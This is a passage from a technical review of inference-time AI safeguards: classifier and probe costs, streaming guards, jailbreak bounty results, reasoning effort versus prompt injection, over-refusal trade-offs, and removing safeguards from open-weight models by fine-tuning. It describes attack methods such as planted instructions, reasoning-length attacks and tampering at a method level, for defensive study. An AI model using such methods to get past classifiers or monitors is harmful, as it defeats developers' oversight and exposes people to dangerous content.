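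The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any system in the table (150/3.5 is about 43). Relative to the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1 percent of compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, which fits the table, since 3.5 percent of the original 23.7 percent is 0.8 percent. The refusal rate comes from a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, over a month in which the system scored live traffic without acting on its verdicts ("shadow" mode). Sonnet is a smaller model than Opus, so the same classifier would probably add a larger percentage to its compute.

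Anthropic describes the 0.05 percent refusal rate as an 87 percent drop from the original system, which is correct relative to the 0.38 points measured in 2025. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their own copy of the older design refused 0.073 percent of queries, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate designs refused slightly fewer queries than the final one. The 0.05 percent also includes every query the system flagged, and some may have been flagged correctly.

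The 198,000 attempts against the final system are weaker evidence of protection than their number suggests. They produced one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that extracts at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer on more than five of eight forbidden questions. If the final system were as weak as the older design, that many attempts would produce 3.7 such attacks on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time, so the result suggests an improvement but does not prove it. The team also changed the target questions and the bounty payments between rounds, which makes the rounds harder to compare. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that works on all eight questions, against the final system in more than 1,700 hours. Bounty participants found none against the two-model cascade either, but experts working outside the program did, with substantial effort and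 automated tools.

A successful attack may still leave the attacker with a weaker model. Two of the newer attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of expert-level science questions from 74 percent to 49 percent in one case and 32 percent in the other.

Other developers may pay more for oversight: OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors.

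### Probes that reuse the model's own work

Most of the saving in the final Anthropic system comes from the probe. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token. A separate classifier reads the same text and computes its own activations from the beginning. A linear probe takes the ones the guarded model has already produced and calculates

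P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ is the function that turned reward gaps into preferences earlier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give an example with Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

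Training a probe to classify unfinished text is tricky because the labels apply to whole exchanges. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50 percent estimate throughout that paragraph. The team instead concentrated the training signal on the tokens where the probe gave the highest estimates of harm, which puts little weight on the harmless opening. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not stop an answer. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and an equal mix of the two did better than either because their mistakes tended to differ. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions.

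In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried something between a probe and a full classifier. They copied the guarded model's final layer and retrained only the copy to detect requests about biological weapons. The classifier shares all the earlier layers with the guarded model, so it adds one layer of compute, which they put at 4.25 percent for illustration because the real architecture is confidential. It slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25 percent. Retraining more layers brought no clear gain. Their best linear probes added almost no compute and matched a separate classifier that added 2 percent.

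They also considered training the guarded model itself to resist or detect attacks, but decided against it because it could harm the model's other abilities, complicate an already complex training process and make faults harder to patch. The study covered only prompts, and its attackers had been trying to beat other systems, so it provides little evidence of how well a single retrained layer would withstand direct attacks.

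Google has deployed probes in Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect prompts seeking help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from legitimate security work. Their best probes had error rates comparable to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also combined a probe with Flash, though in a different way from Anthropic. A very low probe score clears the prompt, a very high one flags it, and only scores in between go to Flash. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Flash gave fewer errors than using the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. A cheaper setting still made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

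Long prompts were the main difficulty. If 50 tokens in a 50,000-token prompt are dangerous, they make up only a thousandth of the average when a probe averages over the whole prompt. Training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much, so Kramár and colleagues trained mostly on short ones and changed how the probe combines its token scores, for example by taking the highest score instead of the average. The probes could then handle long prompts, but they did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

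A probe in production also adds more to serving time than its own calculations take. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, attaches a somewhat larger detector to the activations of a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model and adds 0.82 to 2.26 percent to total serving time. Much of the work went into keeping the detector from making the GPU wait, because a badly placed data transfer can stall every request in a batch and add far more delay than the detector's calculations.

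Detectors that take little compute can still refuse a lot of queries. Alibaba's *PGuard* flagged 3.7 to 5.1 percent of harmless text queries, depending on the version. At that rate, a million harmless queries a day would produce at least 37,000 false alarms. Anthropic's classifier flagged 0.05 percent of queries, which would be 500 flags in all on a million queries. The comparison is uneven because Alibaba's detector covers 29 categories of harm and Anthropic's covers a few kinds of weapon, but developers who want broad coverage should expect a refusal rate closer to Alibaba's.

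### Checking every token, sentence or answer

A classifier that reads only finished answers leaves the developer with two poor options. Holding the answer back until the check finishes gives up streaming, while showing it immediately means that a user may read harmful text before the classifier has judged it. Streaming guards avoid this by checking as the model writes, and whether they slow the answer down depends on the ratio

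time for one check / (time per token × tokens between checks)

As long as the ratio is below 1, each check ends before the next is due.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, timed several guards that check every token. Each decision took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds. That was 24% to 97% of the time the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took to generate a token, so the slowest guard only just kept up. For the 70-billion-parameter version, which generates tokens more slowly, the range was 2.4% to 9.6%.

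The ratio measures delay and excludes the cost of compute. A guard as large as the model it monitors processes the same text, so it can double the compute even if the user never notices a delay. Smaller guards are often good enough. On 813 unsafe answers, the 8-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard, a guard built by Kavumba and colleagues, flagged 92.6 percent by the end of the first unsafe sentence and missed 4.9 percent entirely. The 1-billion-parameter version flagged 92.9 percent by that point and missed 5.5 percent. To train both versions, the team generated 16 possible continuations of each unfinished answer, had another model score them for harm, and trained the guard to predict the average score.

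Checking whole sentences gives the guard more to go on. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, hold each sentence in a buffer and show it once the guard has cleared it, while the model writes the next. They estimated the delay by replaying answers of 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks, with a guard that takes 36 milliseconds per check:

| When the guard checks | Added delay | What the user may see |
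|---|---|---|
| Once, after the whole answer | 36 ms | unsafe text, if the answer has already streamed |
| After each chunk, with the model waiting | 576 ms | only checked text |
| After each chunk, while the model writes the next | 36 ms | only checked text |

The third row holds for models that write up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model finishes a chunk in 31 milliseconds, and the ratio rises to 1.15 and the added delay to 102.5 milliseconds. The table leaves out the wait for the first chunk. At 50 tokens a second, the first words would appear about a fifth of a second later than with ordinary streaming, which few people would mind in a chat.

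Frequent checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If each check independently had a 0.5 percent chance of flagging a harmless answer, 16 checks would stop 7.7 percent of harmless answers, and 160 checks would stop 55 percent. The real effect is smaller because successive checks are far from independent, but it explains why guards that run at every token smooth their scores or, like StreamGuard, require two alarms in a row. Yu and colleagues report that SentGuard caught 90.5 percent of unsafe answers within two sentences and flagged 7.41 percent of safe ones at some point. The false alarm rate on ordinary traffic should be lower, because the test sets contain many harmless answers that resemble harmful ones.

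For live chat, when the guard is a separate model, it seems best to check each sentence while the main model keeps writing. A probe needs little enough compute to run at every token. Whole-answer checks suit batch jobs, as well as best-of-n, where the user has to wait for complete answers anyway.

### Compared with best-of-n

Best-of-2 adds 100 percent to the compute used to write answers, and best-of-16 adds 1,500 percent. Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7 percent, and its newer ones add about 1 percent. Scoring takes little compute in both methods, but best-of-n also has to generate extra answers. On Anthropic's 2025 inference bill, a 1 percent overhead would be $27 million and a 23.7 percent overhead would be $640 million. Using best-of-16 for every answer would add about $40 billion.

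Whether screening uses less compute than training depends on the number of queries. In the InstructGPT example, a screening overhead of 1 percent uses as much compute as the RLHF run after about 5 billion queries, compared with 3.2 million for best-of-16. A service answering a billion queries a week would reach that point in about five weeks. A very large developer therefore saves no compute by screening instead of training, if training would give the same protection. Such a developer still screens because the replayed bounty prompts suggest that ordinary training gives much less protection.

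These percentages also omit the set-up costs. Each new set of rules needs synthetic data, a training run and people to attack the resulting classifier. Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 in bounties, which is a small sum for a large company but many times the cost of the small firm's RLHF run.

### What classifiers cannot do

A classifier blocks some answers and leaves the rest unchanged. At a 0.05 percent refusal rate, 99.95 percent of answers keep whatever mistakes, flattery and padding they had. On a test of ordinary requests, the guarded model's win rate against the unguarded one would be 50 percent at best. Best-of-n and RLHF can raise the win rate above 50 percent, so a classifier can replace them only where the aim is to prevent a defined kind of harm.

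Blocking also leaves the user without an answer, even when the request had a safe and useful one. The developer could respond to each block by generating 15 more answers and returning one that passes the classifier. At a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, this would add only about 0.75 percent to the compute used for generation. But it would also give attackers more chances to get a harmful answer past the classifier. If a harmful answer escapes detection 1 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 escapes is about 15 percent. Generating more answers therefore makes sense for mild categories of harm, and a plain refusal makes sense for the worst ones.

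The rules in a classifier's constitution also have to describe the harm in advance. A weapons classifier will not stop a model from helping with fraud. Extending the constitution to cover fraud requires new training data and probably causes more refusals, though updating a small classifier is usually quicker than retraining the model. The protection depends on the developer controlling the server, because anyone who runs a downloaded copy of the model can leave the classifier out.

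## Whether longer reasoning makes a model safer

Longer reasoning might prevent an unsafe answer or improve it, while a classifier can only block it. A developer can request more reasoning tokens without changing the weights or running a second model, and the extra reasoning gives the model more opportunity to detect harmful requests or instructions planted in documents.

### OpenAI's result

The first strong evidence that longer reasoning can make a model safer came from OpenAI in January 2025. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, at increasing levels of reasoning effort. They did not adversarially train the models for these tasks or tell them what kind of attack to expect. Adversarial training, the standard defence, trains a model on attacked inputs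 and requires the developer to guess what attackers will do.

Most of the tasks had one right answer, so it was clear whether an attack had succeeded. In some, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring a marked passage, which the attacker controlled and used to try to make the model return a particular wrong number. In others, the model answered a factual question from a web page that contained planted instructions (prompt injection). The team also used many-shot attacks, an automated attacker that adapted over up to 25 attempts, and attacks optimized with access to the model's weights.

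In many of these settings, attack success fell towards zero as reasoning grew, for any fixed amount of attacker effort. But when the attacker tried to make the model output seven times the correct answer, a little extra reasoning at first helped the attack, probably because the model needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instruction. Attacks that used the model's weights were harder to stop. More reasoning made these attacks less successful in nearly every task, but strong versions still often worked at the highest reasoning levels tested.

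### Where the gain stopped

The results were much weaker on requests for harmful information. The automated attacker could rephrase these requests, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to ambiguity, since much of the information has both harmful and legitimate uses. Once the attacker had removed the obvious bad intent, an answer could count as a successful attack without breaking OpenAI's policies. More reasoning did improve the score when 35 known jailbreaks were applied to 60 prohibited requests. That score averaged the worst tenth of the answers to each request.

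Forty human attackers also tried to get o1-preview to violate OpenAI's content policies, without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. They continued at each level until they had 20 successful prompts, and the team then tried those prompts on the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
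| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level roughly doubled the effort attackers needed, which is useful but far from stopping them. If each attempt had the same chance of success, an average over 20 successes would have a margin of error of roughly 40 percent. On that assumption, levels 2 to 4 cannot be distinguished, and the doubling from lowest to highest is only moderately certain. The bottom row probably exaggerates the benefit, because a quarter of the prompts tried at level 5 had only needed to beat level 1, whereas every prompt tried at level 1 had already beaten a higher level.

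Reasoning also gave attackers something new to target. One kind of attack makes the model reason less, and it worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A monitor can detect it by looking for unusually short reasoning. Another kind draws the model into long, unproductive reasoning. At all but the lowest effort setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases with the most reasoning than in the median case. Raising the effort setting helps on average, but unusually long reasoning is a warning sign.

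Zaremba and colleagues list four things a model needs to respond safely under attack: the ability to tell instructions from data, clear rules, knowledge of those rules, and the ability to apply them correctly to unfamiliar inputs. They claim that extra reasoning helps only with applying the rules.

### Open models and visible reasoning

OpenAI gave few details of how it increased the reasoning, so developers can't learn from its study how many tokens a given amount of protection requires. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) set explicit reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens for 12 open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including models from the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Phi families. When a model reached its budget, the software ended the reasoning and made it answer. If a model was about to stop before then, the software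 prompted it to continue.

The gains appeared in these smaller models too. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35 percent of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75 percent with 16,000. Its success at keeping a secret in its prompt rose from around 60 to 80 percent. In both tests the prompt stated the rule to follow, and longer reasoning gave the model more chance to apply it. The extra tokens made little difference on openly harmful requests, where the model had to rely on its training. Qwen3-8B refused about 70 percent of these requests at every budget.

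These figures cover only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for prohibited content, the trend reversed. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the share of prompt-injection tests with clean reasoning fell from about 90 percent at 100 tokens to below 20 percent at 16,000. Scores fell by around 60 points on secret-keeping tests and by 20 to 40 points on harmful requests across the models.

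They explain the reversal with a simple formula. If each token of reasoning carries at least a small chance *p* of revealing something it shouldn't, then over *L* tokens

P(at least one leak) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 1 percent after 100 tokens and 80 percent after 16,000. The risk per token probably isn't constant in real reasoning, but a leak stays in the text once it happens, so the total risk can only rise with length.

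Wu and colleagues acknowledge that how much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A planted instruction that appears in the reasoning does no harm by itself if the final answer ignores it. But if a secret key or instructions for making a weapon appear there, they leak as soon as the attacker can read the reasoning. Large vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally hide the raw reasoning, but anyone running an open-weight model can see it.

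Hiding the reasoning removes only some of the risk. Models now call outside tools while they reason, and an unsafe call does harm even if no one sees the reasoning. Wu and colleagues simulated such calls and found that Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe ones 100 percent of the time with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens and about 87 percent of the time with 8,000. This evidence is preliminary because none of the models could actually call tools. In a public contest, attackers also got each of OpenAI's two o1 models to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

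### What training has to supply first

Longer reasoning also helped little against attacks using images in OpenAI's study. On pictures altered to fool an image classifier, attacks on a version of o1 succeeded 46 percent of the time with little reasoning and 39 percent at the highest level shown. To explain this, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*. They hypothesize that extra run-time compute protects a model more when its training data resembled the attacked inputs. A model that misperceives an altered picture will reason from a false description. In one of their examples, a model without adversarial training described an altered photograph of a water bird as a person swimming, and further reasoning could not correct the mistake.

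One study tested three related vision-language models that had received different amounts of adversarial training. In one experiment, the extra compute came from repeating a protective instruction in the prompt, and the researchers counted the optimization steps an attacker with access to the weights needed to succeed. In another, the models classified 200 altered images, either directly or after reasoning briefly.

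| Model | Adversarial training | Attack steps needed, no instruction → five repeats | Accuracy on altered images, direct → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | none | 6.2 → 7.4 | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | light, image encoder only | 6.7 → 9.2 | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | extensive | 25.4 → 63.2 | 62.0% → 73.0% |

The attack-step results fit the hypothesis well. When the attacks altered the images heavily, repeating the instruction made the most robust model two and a half times as hard to break and barely helped the model with no adversarial training. With smaller alterations, closer to what the lightly trained model had seen in training, the instruction helped that model more, raising the number of attack steps needed to break it from 18.8 to 27.2.

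The classification results are less decisive. McDonald and colleagues report a significant gain from reasoning only for the two models with adversarial training, but they used a strict significance threshold. Reasoning corrected a net 13 images for the untrained model, 19 for the lightly trained one and 22 for the extensively trained one, so the gains differ in degree. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained little. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B went from 27.0 to 27.5 percent and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B from 13 to 18.

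They also tested a 20-billion-parameter model trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Thousands of reasoning tokens per image significantly improved its results on altered images, but only after the team made its image encoder more robust with a short fine-tuning run on a single four-GPU machine. That run is a small fixed cost, and without it the developer pays for reasoning on every query and gets little protection. However, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images. With reasoning, the LLaVA model without adversarial training classified 82 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 71 and 72.5 percent for the adversarially trained models.

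### Training a model to reason over written rules

Deliberative alignment deals with another of the four requirements, knowledge of the rules. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). It goes roughly as follows:

1. Give a reasoning model a prompt together with the relevant written safety rules, and have it reason about the rules before answering.
2. Use a judge model that can also see the rules to keep the best examples.
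3. Remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and the answers, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the judge scores answers against the rules.

The method combines training-time and inference-time alignment. The developer pays once to train the rules into the model, then pays for reasoning tokens on every query so the model can apply them. A purely inference-time version would put the rules in the system prompt, as Wu and colleagues did with their one-line instructions. A prompt is easy to change, but a full policy can be long, which adds to the cost of every conversation.

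A gain from more reasoning can therefore depend on training as well as inference compute. Zaremba and colleagues did no adversarial training for their tasks, but their tests on harmful requests relied on what the models had learned about OpenAI's policies in earlier safety training. Separating the two contributions would require comparing models with and without that training, each at low and high reasoning effort. McDonald and colleagues came close to this design for images.

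### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

Most safety tests state the harmful request openly. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, studied requests whose harmful aim becomes clear only when the model combines information from different parts of a document. Their tests, based on 100 harmful requests, covered 15 models. When a document stated the request outright, the models avoided fulfilling it at least 95 percent of the time on average. When they had to infer it, the average was 55 percent with no surrounding text and 42 percent in documents of 64,000 tokens. Comprehension was not the obstacle, since GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, worked out harmless aims hidden in the same way 95 to 100 percent of the time.

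Here, more reasoning greatly increased the share of answers that did not fulfil the harmful aim. The table gives this share for GPT-oss-120b with 0 and 64,000 tokens of surrounding text, and for GPT-oss-20b with 16,000.

| Reasoning effort | 120b, no extra text | 120b, 64,000 tokens | 20b, 16,000 tokens | Reasoning length, 20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% | 7% | 311 characters |
| Medium | 91% | 40% | 60% | 1,949 characters |
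| High | 92% | 63% | 76% | 3,884 characters |

The gains shrink as effort rises. For the smaller model, going from low to medium effort added about 3.2 points per hundred characters of reasoning, and going from medium to high added 0.8. The paper also averages the larger model's results across all document lengths, but its 27.0 percent average for low effort conflicts with the table, where the 72 and 12 alone put the average at 28 or higher.

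This protection takes little compute compared with best-of-n. Assuming about four characters per token, high effort on the smaller model used roughly 900 more tokens than low effort, about as many as best-of-4 adds when answers are 300 tokens long. The share of safe responses rose from 7 to 76 percent.

Fu and colleagues read the smaller model's reasoning to find out why it improved. At low effort, the model pieced together the aim without recognizing it as harmful in 72.7 percent of cases, compared with 13.0 percent at high effort. The rate at which it noted the danger but complied anyway fell less, from 20.3 to 10.0 percent.

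The scoring was lenient. The judge graded answers from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as unsafe, so a partly harmful answer counted as safe. The effort experiments also covered only harmful aims, so they don't show whether the models at high effort had become better at spotting harm or more inclined to refuse in general.

### Whether thinking separates harmful from harmless requests

Over-refusal is central to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026). The study tested four open-weight reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B) on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each answer was a refusal.

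One study sampled 32 answers to each prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, then compared the majority outcomes. Thinking did not change the outcome for 70 to 97 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where it did, no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones. Thinking tended to make Qwen, Olmo and Phi comply more with both kinds of request, and GPT-OSS refuse more of both.

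Whether a model would refuse or comply was largely predictable from the start of its reasoning. Ri and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's internal activity at the first token of reasoning. Given one case that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the probe ranked them correctly 84 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the model. A probe given only the text of that token did little better than chance. Once the model had written a fifth of its reasoning, repeated continuations from that point nearly always ended the same way.

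In 15 to 34 percent of the samples, the reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but 71 to 92 percent of these switches had no measurable effect on the final answer. The rest nearly always moved the answer in the direction the reasoning suggested, so real deliberation occurs but is rare.

Fu and colleagues found large gains from reasoning in GPT-oss-20b, while Ri and colleagues found little benefit in the same model. Different prompts probably explain much of the gap. Reasoning can help a model identify a harmful aim that has to be inferred, but if the request states the aim openly, the model has the information it needs before it writes anything. Part of Fu and colleagues' result could also come from the model refusing more often in general, since Ri and colleagues found that thinking pushed GPT-OSS toward refusal.

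Ri and colleagues also tried to make the models safer through run-time interventions and further training. The table compares one method of each kind. SafePath-ZS inserts a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning. RAPO trains the model to include more safety analysis in its reasoning when the prompt is riskier. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests the model complied with, then the share of harmless requests it refused.

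| Model | No added defence | Reminder at run time | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% | 34.7% / 35.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 30.7% / 49.1% | 17.7% / 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 55.4% / 53.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% | 44.0% / 67.5% |

The team chose unusually hard prompts, so these error rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. The Olmo row gives a fairly direct comparison of the two methods. Both led the model to refuse about half the harmless requests, but the trained model complied with harmful ones at a rate 13 percentage points lower. On Phi and GPT-OSS, the same training recipe raised both error rates. The reminder takes almost no extra compute and reduced harmful answers in every model, but it also increased over-refusal in every model.

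Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences they tested mostly shift a model between too much compliance and too much refusal. That description fits the reminder better than the training. On Qwen, RAPO cut compliance with harmful requests by 52 points and raised refusals of harmless ones by 29. This difference alone doesn't prove that the model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because a model that complies with nearly everything can easily gain more on one measure than it loses on the other. All four models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the tests covered only refusal and compliance, not privacy, deception or long conversations.

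### Parallel search instead of longer reasoning

A developer can also spend the compute on several candidate answers, as in best-of-n. Wu and colleagues left the safety of such parallel methods to future work. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested them on Llama 3 8B against prefilling attacks, which interfere with how an answer begins. They used Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier, as the reward model.

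Tree search did worse than best-of-n on safety at equal compute, contrary to the expectation that it would do better, as it does on reasoning problems. Tree search scores partial answers as the model writes them, drops the weak ones and extends the strong ones. With about 90 trillion operations (TFLOP) per query, about half of the attacks succeeded against best-of-n, compared with around 70 percent against one form of tree search and around 80 percent against another.

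Scoring explains most of the difference. Best-of-n calls the reward model once per finished answer, whereas tree search calls it for every candidate next step of every partial answer. Considering four continuations at each step instead of two cut attack success from 78 to 56 percent but raised compute from 122 to 320 TFLOP. Search methods for mathematics can also take a majority vote on final answers, but replies to harmful requests have no single correct answer to vote on.

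Saffron, the method Qiu and colleagues propose, uses a reward model that scores every possible next token for a partial answer in one call. If the search is extending 16 partial answers with 20 plausible next tokens each, Saffron needs 16 reward-model calls for that step instead of the 320 that ordinary tree search would need. To train the reward model, the team had Llama Guard score the text so far at each token in a large dialogue dataset, which gave about 4 million labels. They then fine-tuned a copy of Llama Guard to predict those scores, and most of its predictions were within one point on a scale from −10 to 10. Tokens that never appeared in the training text could get arbitrary scores, so the search ignores them.

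The table shows how many attacks succeeded when every method had the same compute budget.

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-n | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Saffron needed roughly 60 TFLOP to bring attack success down to about 40 percent, and the best rival needed 190. Assuming two operations per parameter per token, Llama 3 8B uses about 2 TFLOP to read a 100-token prompt and write a 32-token reply, so Saffron took around 30 times the compute of a plain answer. Each doubling of the number of partial answers in the search, from 1 to 64, cut attack success by about 8 percentage points on average, but even at 64 a third of the attacks succeeded.

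The main experiments stopped each answer after 32 tokens and did not measure over-refusal, so they provide little evidence about full-length replies or harmless requests. The comparison also omits the use of the same classifier that needs the least compute: running Llama Guard once on a single answer and blocking it if the score is bad. That would add about an eighth to the compute for writing the answer, since Llama Guard is about an eighth the size of the model. But search, unlike blocking, can return a usable reply. In one example, Saffron answered a question about suicide by declining to give the information and pointing the user to a crisis hotline.

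## What protection is left when weights are released

Best-of-n, guided decoding, safety classifiers and system prompts are all software around a model, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

Developers also cannot take a release back. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model from their listings, which deters many casual users (Bengio, Clare et al., *International AI Safety Report*, 2026), but copies already saved or posted elsewhere stay in use. Licence terms add little protection. Meta's open-weight models have allegedly served Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

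### Who decides whether the safeguards run

| Where the model runs | Who decides whether the safeguards run | Can the developer withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | the developer | yes |
| A cloud company's servers, under contract | the developer and the cloud company | yes, if the contract allows it |
| The servers of a host that downloaded open weights | the host | no |
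| A private user's machine | the user | no |
| A thief's machine | the thief | no |

A host that serves an open-weight model pays for every safeguard itself. If it competes on price, it has a strong reason to leave out best-of-16 but much less reason to drop a classifier that adds a few percent to its costs. Its customers cannot switch the classifier off, but if it blocks their request, they can try another host or download the weights.

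Running the largest models privately takes a lot of hardware and skill. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. They also warn that such a group can strip the safeguards and publish the modified model, which people with far less skill can then download and run.

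Theft of the weights is the worst case for a developer that relies on run-time safety, since closed models are on average more capable than open ones. According to Bengio and colleagues, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. But they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and some of the necessary security work would take years. A thief would also lack a company's legal or commercial reasons to keep safeguards on. A classifier protects a closed model only while its weights stay secret, so part of the cost of guarding the weights should be counted as a cost of run-time safety.

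### Further training can undo refusals

Training-time alignment still offers some protection after release because it is part of the weights, so a downloaded model that is run unchanged keeps its refusals. But those refusals came from fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning can remove them. Bengio and colleagues report that bad actors can disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples, and Tse and colleagues add that a small number of examples is enough.

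Some defences that developers designed to go deeper than refusals are even easier to undo. "Unlearning" is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching the model to withhold it. In a November 2025 update to the safety report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) say that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. That figure applies only to unlearning, though people sometimes quote it for safety training in general. Tse and colleagues cite a case in which ten unrelated examples were enough, and they conclude that unlearning tends to hide knowledge without removing it.

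Removal can also happen by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to their own purposes, and standard evaluations often missed the change. The medical and financial models that AlignBeam was built to repair had the same problem. A firm that fine-tunes an open model should therefore retest the model's refusals. It may also want a separate classifier, which fine-tuning the model does not change. A probe is less dependable because it reads the activations that fine-tuning changes.

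Only the first removal has to be paid for in full, because whoever does it can share the modified copy:

cost per misuser = cost of removing the safeguard / number of people who use the modified copy

If removing a model's safeguards costs $10,000 and 1,000 people use the result, the cost is $10 per person. Making removal ten times as expensive helps, but much less than it would if every misuser had to remove the safeguards alone. Platforms can make modified copies harder to get by taking them down, although this merely delays people who know where else to look.

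It is also hard to say how much any given safeguard hinders removal. *TamperBench* (2026) attributes this to differences in the attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success that studies use. It offers a common toolkit and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Refusal training and unlearning both try to suppress what a model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the learning instead, by removing text about dual-use biology (knowledge with both beneficial and dangerous applications) from the pretraining data. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, including one on unfiltered data for comparison.

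The filter worked in two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. A simple text search then flagged training documents that contained at least two of the terms. This flagged 8.42 percent of the documents in the main pretraining set.
2. A small classifier could review the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training set.

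The strongest version skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document. A milder version used the classifier only in the last phase of training, where it cut the share of discarded documents from 9.36 to 4.96 percent.

The team measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Models can do well on this test without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four options. The team therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

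Before any tampering, the filtered models did about as well as models protected by "circuit breaking", a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics. Neither method did much harm to general knowledge. But the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over ten times as much as the post-training defences did. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text soon made circuit breaking ineffective but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The result for ordinary text may be more useful to a firm that wants to adapt an open model to its own documents.

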